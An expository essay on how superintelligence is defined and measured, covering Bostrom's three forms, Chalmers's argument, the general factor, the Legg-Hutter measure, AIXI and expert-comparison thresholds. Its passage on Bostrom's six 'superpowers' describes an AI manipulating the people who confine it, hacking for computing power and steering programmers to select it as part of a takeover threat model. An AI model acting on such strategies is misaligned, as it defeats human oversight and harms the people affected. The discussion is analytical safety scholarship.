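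Bostrom sets a high threshold for collective superintelligence. A world population 50% larger would not meet it, nor would a teaching method that fitted a six-hour school day into four hours. But the threshold is relative to the early twenty-first century. The human population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago, and people have invented writing and printing. Bostrom says that humanity might already be close to a collective superintelligence by Pleistocene standards.

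His main example is MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If a scientist like Newton or Einstein appears once in every 10 billion people, a planet of seven quadrillion would have 700,000 of them alive at once. He thinks people there would develop new ideas very quickly.

One reader disputed this in the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, 2014 notes for an online reading group on the book. By his unpublished count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, and he guessed that the number of scientists rose about as much. The total number of advances would then have stayed roughly level, because scientists can only absorb so much of one another's work. Another reader replied that earlier scientists had made the easiest discoveries, and doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size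 in the 1700s.

The reply is a good defence of large scientific communities, but it doesn't show that a million times as many scientists would make a million times as many discoveries. They would probably make far fewer, because people can discover general relativity only once. MegaEarth might still qualify as a superintelligence if it got only a small part of that millionfold increase.

Speed is often more useful than numbers. Suppose a job takes one person 1,000 days, and a tenth of it consists of steps that must be done in sequence. A thousand people could finish the other 900 days' work in about a day, but the sequential steps would still take 100 days. One mind running a thousand times faster would do the whole job in a day. *Superintelligence 5* argues more generally that a comparable fast mind can do anything a group can, at least as well. A group brings different knowledge and approaches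 to a problem, but a fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

If that is right, collective superintelligence is more a way of building something intelligent than a separate kind of intelligence. It still deserves its own name because, when Bostrom was writing, groups of human-level minds existed but very fast human-level minds did not.

### Quality superintelligence

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom admits the idea is murky, since nobody has met a mind of better quality than the best human minds. He explains it by looking at minds that lack something we have.

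Bostrom says the intelligence of a quality superintelligence would be at least as superior to ours as ours is to that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He argues that neither speed nor numbers explains our advantage over these animals. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours. Ants live in large, well-ordered societies, while even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have language and can reason abstractly. He concludes that much of the difference lies in specific features of the human brain.

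The other cases are human, such as people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise or hum a simple tune, though most are otherwise normal. So our talents depend partly on specialised circuits, and general brainpower cannot always replace a missing one. Bostrom then suggests that there may be talents no human has, because nobody has the circuits for them. He says we would become superintelligent if we gained a set of circuits as useful as those for complex language.

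Amusia is good evidence that a person can lack a talent, but weaker evidence that there are talents all humans lack, because other people have whatever a person with amusia lacks. Whether such talents exist, and whether a fast enough human could manage without them, is still disputed.

Bostrom suggests two ways in which a machine might think better than a person. Seeing a room in three dimensions takes an enormous amount of computation but feels effortless because part of the brain specialises in it, while textbook geometry problems feel hard because no part of the brain specialises in them. A machine could have equally specialised support for engineering, programming or business strategy. It could also hold far more in mind at once than the four or five items a person can, and so immediately see relationships that we have to work out.

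That is close to Spinoza's intuitive knowledge, and it raises the FAQ's concern again that the distinction may not be clear-cut. If we can get the same answer slowly with pencil and paper, the machine's advantage looks like speed. The machine clearly has an advantage in quality only if we couldn't reach some answers even with unlimited paper.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compares the three forms by their reach. A mind's direct reach is the set of problems it can solve as it is, and its indirect reach adds those it could solve after building a better mind.

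Bostrom doubts that the three forms of superintelligence have a definite order of direct reach, because the order depends heavily on how fast the speed superintelligence is or how large the collective is. Other things being equal, a speed superintelligence is best at long sequences of steps, and a collective superintelligence is best at work that divides into parts or needs many skills. He ranks quality superintelligence highest in "some vague sense", since it could solve problems that the other two in practice could not. He suggests that one genius could write *In Search of Lost Time*, but an office building full of hack writers might not produce anything equal to it.

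The hardest problems would have many interdependent parts, so nobody could solve them piece by piece and check each step. Bostrom wonders whether some of philosophy is like this, and compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do the activity at all.

Bostrom considers the three forms equal in indirect reach, because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others. In his example, the people of MegaEarth could improve how they communicate and work together until they became a single large mind, and then a quality superintelligence. One can also imagine a fast mind spending thousands of years of its own time on research into better minds, or a quality superintelligence designing faster computers and filling them with copies of itself.

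By the same reasoning, humans already have this indirect reach if we can eventually create some form of superintelligence. But any superintelligence could produce the other forms sooner than we could produce our first.

This argument cannot apply to every mind, since Vinge's fast dog would never build anything cleverer than itself. There must be a threshold above which extra time or colleagues are enough to build a cleverer mind, and Bostrom has to assume that human minds are past it, though they might not be. If designing a mind of better quality is a problem that nobody can solve piece by piece, then only a quality superintelligence could do it, no matter how fast a human mind ran.

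Bostrom's best answer is in an earlier chapter, where he points out that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. A fast mind or a large group could likewise work by trial and error, keeping changes that improved results even if it never understood why they worked. This makes it more plausible that all three forms have the same indirect reach. But Bostrom also warns against relying too much on evolution's success. We would find ourselves on a planet where intelligent life had appeared even if that happened on only one in 10<sup>30</sup> planets with simple life, so trial and error might take much longer than our own history suggests.

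### Chess programs and superpowers

The chess program Deep Fritz is not a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, because it is clever only at chess. Bats interpret sonar better than humans do, and calculators are better at arithmetic, but neither qualifies. Bostrom does allow a narrower use of the word if the speaker names the domain. An "engineering superintelligence" would vastly outperform the best current human minds at engineering but might be useless at everything else. Without such a label, the word means a system with superhuman general intelligence.

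Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, adopt the narrower use and give as examples Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero is the better example, since Deep Blue won its match by only 3½ points to 2½, which is not a vast margin. Erler and Müller also say that people typically explain full superintelligence as human intelligence and "more of the same". That description fits a faster mind or a larger group well, but not a mind with talents that no human has.

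A general superintelligence still needs some description of what it could do. Bostrom thinks that familiar scores would be no help. If we learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, he says, we would not even know whether it had as much general intelligence as a normal adult, because it might have special methods for answering test questions and little else. He therefore lists six tasks that matter strategically. A system that is good enough at one of them has the corresponding "superpower":

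- Intelligence amplification is improving minds, including its own.
- Strategising is planning for distant goals and overcoming intelligent opponents.
- Social manipulation is persuading people and states, including the people whose job is to keep the system confined.
- Hacking is finding and exploiting security flaws, for example to steal money or computing power.
- Technology research is designing such things as weapons, surveillance systems and spacecraft.
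- Economic productivity is earning the money to buy influence and equipment.

A full superintelligence would have all six. Bostrom is unsure whether a system could have only some of them for long. A very large group of human-like minds might be hugely productive but poor at strategy. A specialised AI might be able to invent new molecular machines and do nothing else. But he suspects that such an inventor would need broader abilities, because it would have to understand what its users want, predict how a design will behave in the world and cope with unexpected faults.

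A system that began with one superpower might not stay narrow. One with intelligence amplification could give itself the abilities it lacked, and one with only strategy might arrange for human programmers to choose it as the system to improve. Like Good's designer of machines, either system could therefore be on its way to superintelligence while still worse than us at most things.

*Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, introduces the six superpowers as abilities that might be especially important for an AI trying to take control of the world, so they are not meant as a full account of intelligence. They don't include wisdom, and the social skills on the 1998 list appear as manipulation.

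In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) declined to define AGI or superintelligence precisely, because his argument did not depend on where one ends and the other begins. He asks when to launch such a system, considering only the interests of people who are already alive. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with it if they survive the launch, because medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

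That calculation requires only that the machine be good enough at medicine to deliver the extra years. It doesn't require the machine to outperform the best human minds, or to do so in virtually all domains. In this simple model, a medical superintelligence, in the narrow sense Bostrom allowed in 2014, would do just as well as a general one.

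## Can minds above the human level be placed on a single scale?

Bostrom doubted that his three forms of superintelligence have a definite order of direct reach. A single number for intelligence would settle all such comparisons, and several writers have assumed that one exists or tried to define one. Any of these numbers can rank minds, but the ranking and the distances between minds depend on how people space the scale and weight each task.

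### Three grades of machine

Chalmers's 2010 argument that there will be superintelligent machines relies on a scale with three grades. An AI is at least as intelligent as the average human, an AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and an AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers defines the human level by current standards and counts people with computer implants as artificial, so a person whose implant made them more intelligent than anyone alive today would be an AI+.

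He gets from AI+ to AI++ by applying Good's argument about machines that design better machines, one generation at a time. This assumes what he calls a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Whether machines would improve this way is disputed. Genewein and colleagues, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, call sustained growth at an ever-rising rate a strong assumption.

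The mouse comparison depends on distances between minds, which change with the spacing of the scale. If a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human scores 100, the gap is 99 points, so AI++ begins at 199. If we instead use the logarithm of the same score, so that every tenfold increase counts as one step, the mouse scores 0 and the human 2. AI++ then begins at 4, which is 10,000 on the original scale. A machine that scored 500 on the original scale would be superintelligent on that scale but far short of it on the logarithmic one, even though both scales put all minds in the same order.

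Chalmers raised this objection himself. He wrote that if his argument succeeds for one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, for which it fails. He replied that we should consider only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive ones. He also suggested treating each gain as a ratio and setting AI++ at a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times.

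Neither suggestion fully solves the problem. Suppose we replace every score *s* with *s*/(*s* + 100). The order stays the same, but the most intelligent human now scores 0.5 and no mind can reach 1, so nothing could be twice as intelligent as that human. This scale seems perverse, but our intuitions don't clearly support any particular alternative. Most of us are confident that a good mathematician reasons better than a ten-year-old, but we have no idea whether she reasons three times or 300 times better.

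### Two capacities in place of one

Chalmers therefore restates his argument without mentioning intelligence. He needs only two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying: systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more of it. H is a capacity that we care about and that rises with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H some specific kind of reasoning. In the original argument, intelligence was both G and H.

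His formal version depends on two ways in which one quantity can keep up with another:

- G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever system *a* has more G than system *b*, H(*a*)/H(*b*) is at least as large as G(*a*)/G(*b*). A system with 10% more G then has at least 10% more H.
- G *loosely tracks* H if, for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H. H may lag a long way behind G, but enough G always produces more of it.

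G′ is the highest level of G that a system can give to something it builds. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if we can build a system with more G than we have and if G strictly tracks G′ in the line of systems that follows. For example, if G is programming ability and our first machine is 10% better at it than we are, that machine can build one at least 10% better than itself, and so on. If G also loosely tracks H, H will eventually pass any level we name, unless something stops the systems from using their abilities.

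With gains of exactly 10%, G is 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> times our own level after *n* generations. It is 97 times our level after 48 generations and 107 times after 49, so a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If H rises a hundredfold only when G rises a thousandfold, that rise takes 73 generations. If returns diminish, so that the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and keep halving, G levels off about 21% above where it started.

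The rescaling objection still partly applies to this version, because strict tracking compares ratios. If we score human programmers at 100 and take base-10 logarithms, we start at 2, and each generation adds about 0.04. The first gain is then only 2%, later percentage gains are smaller, and the score takes 49 generations to double. G no longer counts as self-amplifying, even though the machines are the same. Loose tracking, by contrast, survives any rescaling that keeps the order and adds no ceiling.

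The restatement is still an improvement, because it is easier to find a sensible unit for one capacity, such as how much working software a programmer produces in a week, than for intelligence as a whole. The restatement also lets us ask about each capacity separately. Chalmers thinks it not especially plausible that better designers will be happier, but somewhat more plausible that they will be better at creating happy systems. He says it is an open question how far the abilities of machines will rise together, and warns that correlations found in humans may not hold in artificial systems.

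### The general factor in human test scores

Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, proposed the general factor, *g*, in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In his theory, a student's mark in English is the sum of *g* plus an ability specific to English plus random error. A mark in mathematics combines the same *g* with a different specific ability. The theory can be tested because it predicts that marks in different subjects will be uncorrelated once we control for *g*.

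Spearman's own data roughly fitted this prediction, but larger data sets did not. Psychologists then added further factors for narrower groups of abilities and kept *g* as the leading one. Krakauer (2026) says in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the leading factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in people's scores.

There is good evidence that *g* is stable and useful. Krakauer reports that general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate with one another above 0.95, and that *g* predicts how well people do at work and in education. But he distinguishes psychometric *g*, a regularity in the scores that hardly anybody denies, from psychological *g*, a single thing in the mind that would cause the regularity, such as the speed at which a brain works.

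In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that test scores do not support psychological *g*. As a matter of algebra, any set of measurements that are all positively correlated has a leading factor that correlates positively with every one of them. That factor also tends to account for a large share of the variance. When Shalizi generated 1,000 random patterns of positive correlation among five imaginary tests, with no causes behind them, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average.

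Shalizi's most striking example uses a model that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson devised in the 1910s. He gave 1,000 simulated people 2,766 abilities, each independent of the others, and made up 11 tests. Each test added together hundreds of abilities, some of which other tests also used, but only three abilities were used in all 11. One factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical check found no sign that a second factor was needed. The tests were correlated because they drew on overlapping sets of abilities, even though no general ability existed. When he repeated the whole simulation 1,000 times, one factor accounted for 29% of the variance on average, which is still close to the third or so that he considers typical of real tests.

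Shalizi does not claim that minds work like this, and real intelligence tests fail the check that his simulated ones passed. He also does not claim to have shown that there is no general ability. He compares the factor to a watch that stopped at twelve, which is no evidence of the time even if it happens to be noon.

The argument shows that we can't infer a single cause from the factor alone. It is a much weaker objection to using *g* as a summary, which may be all we need for ranking people. Shalizi accepts that IQ scores have some power to predict things like college grades and salaries.

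A summary is much less useful for ranking minds above the human level, because it depends on the group it was calculated from. In another of Shalizi's examples, a factor analysis of cars produced a leading factor that was roughly size, since longer cars tend to be heavier, wider and more expensive. The same weights would not be a sensible way to compare a car with an aeroplane. If one cause lay behind all human abilities, we could at least imagine a machine with more of it, but if *g* comes from overlapping abilities, there may be no single quantity that a machine could have more of.

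IQ also has no natural zero and becomes meaningless at high values. Testers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score shows only how someone compares with other people. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in a billion scores above 190, or about eight people alive today. No one can check what a score of 300 would mean, because there is nobody to compare it with.

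### A general factor in AI systems

Researchers have applied the same statistics to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark, or standard set of problems, as a test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early analysis of 29 language models that found several factors, including comprehension and reasoning. The psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac later found a strong general factor across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one, across 156 models. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, and 19 of them had results on all five of his main benchmarks.

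| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early analysis | 29 | HELM, a standard collection | Several factors, the largest with 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with 66% of the variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | A leading component with 90% |
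| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | A leading component with 64% |

These percentages are mostly higher than the human ones, but part of the reason is progress over time. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, later language models are better than early ones at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate across a sample that spans several years. Krakauer points this out, and adds that the models learned from much the same text and that companies train them with known benchmarks in mind.

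He tried to reduce the effect of time by analysing each period separately. The leading component's share peaked at 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, when companies were mainly making their models larger. It fell to 64% after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. He suggests that a second ability had begun to separate from the first, with some models better at searching for solutions and others better at recalling facts.

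That would be an important change, but four models are too few to establish it, as he acknowledges. Four sets of scores can differ in at most three independent ways, so the leading component must account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random.

The researchers also disagree about what the factor measures. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac prefer to call it achievement, since it resembles what a person has learned more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes the strong single factor partly to a fault in the tests, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

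All of these samples contain only language models, which have broadly similar designs. A chess computer and a pocket calculator would each get one very high score and many zeros, and adding enough machines like them would weaken the general factor. So the results give some support for comparing language models on a single scale, but very little for placing every possible mind on one.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

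Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that did not depend on any group of test-takers. They turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

Its terms are as follows:

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its score.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which sets a task by paying rewards. The sum, Σ, covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
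- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A trillion random digits have high complexity.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves it.

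There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, to justify giving simple ones more weight. If a test question is to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and then 58. Intelligent people answer 10, so Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for expecting simple patterns.

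A measure of intelligence can show, at most, that one mind does better than another on average. In one example, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. Any sensible player says yes by the thirteenth note, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to that one, so a player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might survive.

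*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor is a rule for choosing which explanation to believe, and it does not obviously follow that success at simple tasks should count for more when we measure ability. Most people would probably say that it should count for less on a mathematics exam.

The formula does give sensible results for simple agents. Legg and Hutter compare several:

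- An agent that acts at random scores low, because it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern.
- Deep Blue also scores very low. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and it can do nothing else.
- An agent that records which action has paid best after each observation, and usually repeats it, scores higher than either.
- An agent that also plans two steps ahead does better still. In a playground environment, resting at the bottom of a slide pays a little at once, while climbing pays nothing until the agent slides down, when it pays much more. Only an agent that looks ahead will reliably choose to climb.

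They do not know how humans would score on the measure. Much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, and they suggest that people might not score very highly compared with some learning programs. This makes it hard to define superintelligence with the measure, because we cannot tell whether a machine is far above the human score without knowing that score.

A small example shows how the weights work. Suppose there are only two tasks, a simple one with K = 1 and a more complex one with K = 3. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Agent A is good at the simple task, and agent B is good at the complex one:

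| Agent | Reward at simple task | Reward at complex task | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4125 | 0.525 |

With the original weights, A's score is 0.9/2 + 0.2/8 = 0.475, and B's is 0.6/2 + 0.9/8 = 0.4125, so A is more intelligent. If we swap the weights, B is more intelligent, though neither agent has changed. Like the coder and the writer, A and B are minds that a cautious rule would leave unranked. A weighted sum ranks them only because somebody has chosen the weights.

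### AIXI at the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined before he and Legg proposed the measure. AIXI starts with the hypothesis that it could be in any computable environment, and gives each environment a probability that halves for each extra bit of complexity. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted what happened and lowers the others. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

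AIXI therefore explores when it expects what it learns to increase its reward later, and stops once it is sure enough. No other agent can get more reward on average, given those weights. But Legg and Hutter based the measure on earlier equations for AIXI, so AIXI ranks first partly by definition. Its rank is not independent evidence that AIXI is what we mean by a perfect mind.

AIXI can also lose in a particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that agents that start out knowing about the Earth would do better here than AIXI, which starts with no such knowledge. For example, AIXI would be unsafe the first time it drove a car. Genewein and colleagues make the fair point that we should compare a trained system with an AIXI that has had the same training data. They accept that even then a specialised program may do better on a particular set of tests. AIXI is certain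 to win only once the range of tests is wide enough.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a scale with AIXI at the top and all scores between 0 and 1. No agent reaches 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does, and no agent reaches 0, because others always give the maximum. The lowest-scoring agent is as capable as AIXI but tries to get as little reward as possible. By one convention, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. No agent can then be twice as intelligent as a random one, let alone 100 times as intelligent as a human, so Chalmers's fixed multiple would rule out superintelligence.

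### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program for a task depends on the language it's written in. Chess takes many lines in most languages, but it would take one word in a language with a built-in command for chess. To give K a definite value, we have to choose a reference machine, a theoretical computer that can run any program.

For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because any such machine can run another's programs using an interpreter of fixed length. Changing machines therefore adds at most a fixed number of bits to K. But each one-bit change in a task's K doubles or halves its weight. In the example of agents A and B, a two-bit change in each task is enough to swap the weights 1/2 and 1/8 and reverse the ranking. An interpreter 100 bits long, tiny by the standards of real software, allows a weight to change by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>.

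Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking of agents could depend on the reference machine. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if everyone used simple machines. Leike and Hutter showed eight years later how large it can be. Their method works for any policy, or rule for choosing actions, that a computer can follow. Take the policy of doing nothing:

1. Imagine an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, its reward is zero forever, which the authors call hell.
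2. Choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it gets nearly all the weight.
3. Score agents with that machine. The one that does nothing comes very close to the maximum.

The same trick works against AIXI, in a result headed "Some AIXIs are Stupid". An AIXI that uses such a machine for its beliefs expects hell if it departs from the chosen policy, so it follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never tries anything else, so it never learns that the hell isn't real. If the policy is terrible, this AIXI scores close to the minimum on an ordinary machine.

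These reference machines are unnatural, as Leike and Hutter admit, and nobody would choose one in practice. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. We could require that it and some standard machine have short interpreters for each other, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to find the natural machines by studying how easily each machine simulates the others, and proved that the calculation has no solution. In 2007, Legg and Hutter wrote that their measure did not depend on subjective criteria, but in 2015 Leike and Hutter called it "entirely subjective".

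That is probably too strong for everyday use. Agents that exploit many simple patterns should beat agents that exploit none on any machine a reasonable person would pick. The problem is serious when two capable systems have different strengths, which is when we most want a formula to rank them.

The cautious rule needs no weights, since it ranks one agent above another only if the first is never worse and sometimes better. But Leike and Hutter proved that no agent ranks above any other under this rule. Wherever two agents act differently, some computable environment rewards what one does and punishes the other, as the man with the $10 notes punished the sensible player. So Good's standard of surpassing people in "all" activities makes sense for activities that people actually pursue, but no mind can meet it for every task that a computer could set.

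### Scores that nobody can calculate

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody can calculate a Legg-Hutter score exactly. To be sure a program is the shortest for some task, we have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those will still be running when we check, and each might produce the right output later or run forever.

Alan Turing proved that no program can always tell whether a program will stop or run forever. If one could, we could write a second program that applies the first to its own code and does the opposite, running forever if the result is "stops" and stopping if the result is "runs forever". The first program would be wrong about the second, so the first cannot exist. AIXI relies on the same complexities and is not computable either.

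Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence has none. If they defined randomness by a particular set of checks, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all. For intelligence, Legg and Hutter suggest testing the agent in randomly generated environments and weighting the results appropriately.

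This is a good defence of the definition, but it leaves any actual score uncertain, because a sample of environments might miss the ones that separate two agents. A very high score also doesn't guarantee the kind of intelligence the definition was meant to capture. Leike and Hutter point out that a finite table of what AIXI would do in every situation it could meet in, say, its first million steps could score almost as well as AIXI if later rewards counted for little. Looking up answers seems as hollow as the memorised chess opening that Good complained about, although no computer could work out the entries for every such table.

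Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, returned to these problems in 2026. They say that they do not use the score literally. They use it to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum, so that they can describe AGI as roughly the level of a median human and ASI as far above it without giving an exact score for either. Their replies to the main objections are these:

- On incomputability, they say that programs can approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computing power. They add that the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains, so these are of more theoretical than practical interest.
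- On the reference machine, they repeat that a change adds only a fixed overhead, but accept that it may matter in practice. Their suggested remedy is to train systems on as much data as possible from sources that interest us.
- On the charge that most computable tasks are irrelevant to us, they say that we could limit the measure to tasks of present and future human interest, or give such tasks more weight. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI.

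The last two replies seem right to me as engineering, and they give up the original aim.

 A scale weighted towards human interests measures how useful a mind is for human purposes, and people with different interests would weight it differently.

AIXI also cannot represent a world that contains AIXI or another agent like it, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory lets an agent reason about environments that contain other universal agents.

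### Limits on any intelligence

AIXI needs unlimited computing power, which no physical machine has. Genewein and colleagues therefore insist that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they list limits that would apply to even the best-designed one.

Some limits on minds come from physics. No signal can travel faster than light, and erasing a bit of information always takes a minimum amount of energy. A finite space with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information, so a mind of a given size has a maximum memory. Building things also takes time and materials, and some arrangements of matter that we can describe may be impossible to make.

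Other limits come from missing information. Measurements have finite precision, and small errors in measuring a system like the weather grow until a forecast is useless. Even a perfect reasoner must guess between two doors if one leads to reward, the other leads to ruin, and nothing distinguishes them. AIXI gives this limit a precise form, because no method of prediction can make fewer mistakes than AIXI's when mistakes are averaged over all computable environments using AIXI's weights.

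Mathematics sets limits too. Turing's proof applies to every computer program, including a superintelligent one, and Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. A computer could solve other problems in principle, but they might take far too long. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 60 cities has about 7 × 10<sup>79</sup> possible routes, and no machine could check them one by one.

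Limits of this last kind describe the worst case, so they are often less severe than they look. For example, programs have found the shortest route through tens of thousands of cities by ruling out huge numbers of routes at once. Genewein and colleagues make the same point more generally, and say it is hard to tell from the limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. They think machine intelligence is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least for large groups of AI systems working together, and none of the limits they list gives a reason to expect that it would.

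## Which humans must a superintelligence surpass, and by how much?

A score summed over every computable task doesn't provide a threshold that anyone could check. Researchers who want one compare machines with people instead, so they have to choose which people and decide how large a lead is enough. Many don't specify the lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) defines superintelligent systems as "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks", with no figure for "vastly". It prefers this term to AGI, partly because a dangerous AI might not qualify as AGI if it couldn't fold clothes. But an AI that was bad at manual work might also fall short of "virtually all tasks", and so not qualify as superintelligent either.

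Other authors are more definite about the comparison. Morris and colleagues compare machines with skilled adults, and Genewein and colleagues, in their June 2026 report for Google DeepMind, compare them with large groups of experts. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, measures a machine's lead in units of the gap between the best professionals and typical ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the same unit but measures the gap differently. Chojecki (2025) looks for a statistically clear lead over expert teams in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, which takes its form from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by energy use.

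| Source | People compared | Lead required for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Everyone with the relevant skill | Any lead, on most tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years with 2010 technology | Better results in about a tenth of the time, on virtually all tasks |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | The best human professional | Twice that person's lead over the median professional, at every cognitive task |
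| AI Futures Project | The best humans | Twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Chojecki | Teams of experts | About two standard errors in each family of tasks, plus other conditions |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Humans | "Vastly more capable" |

### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris and colleagues grade performance in five levels. They originally called level 4 "virtuoso" and have since renamed it "exceptional".

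| Level | Standard | Narrow example | Name of a general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Competent AGI |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | Expert AGI |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Exceptional AGI |
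| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | ASI |

"Levels of AGI" gives a general system a rating only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The paper suggests that the required share of tasks is very high but probably not 100 per cent, and it sets no exact figure. It rates the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging AGI, since the system was competent at short essays and simple programming but not at most other tasks.

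The percentiles cover only adults who have the skill in question. For an essay in Welsh, the comparison group is people literate and fluent in Welsh, so a system at the 50th percentile writes Welsh better than almost everyone in the world. No one reaches the median of skilled adults in most skills, because no one has learned most skills. Competent AGI therefore has a much broader range of skills than any person, although it sounds like an average one.

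The best chess player and the best tax lawyer are different people, and an ASI, as a superhuman general system, has to beat both, but not by much. A program that scored slightly more than half the points in a long match with the world chess champion would be at level 5 on the scale, the same level as Stockfish, a chess program that no human has a realistic chance of beating. Most definitions since Good's have included a word like "far" or "greatly", but this one does not.

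Level 5 also covers abilities that people lack. Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals. Because humans cannot do such tasks, an ASI would outperform all of them even if it did the tasks poorly.

### Twenty thousand experts with 2010 technology

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, although they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many of them. They equate this with the competent level of Morris and colleagues. But that level is based on the median skilled adult, a much higher standard than the median human, who can't write Welsh at all, for example.

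They set a far higher bar for ASI. A single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so it would be hard to say whether to compare it with one person or with many. They avoid the question by requiring it to beat large groups of experts at virtually everything. They define a group's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from all of humanity could achieve, whether through its best member or through a team of the ideal size. On a task that committees do badly, such as writing a novel, the ASI therefore has to beat the best novelist, which is harder than beating 20,000 people writing a novel together.

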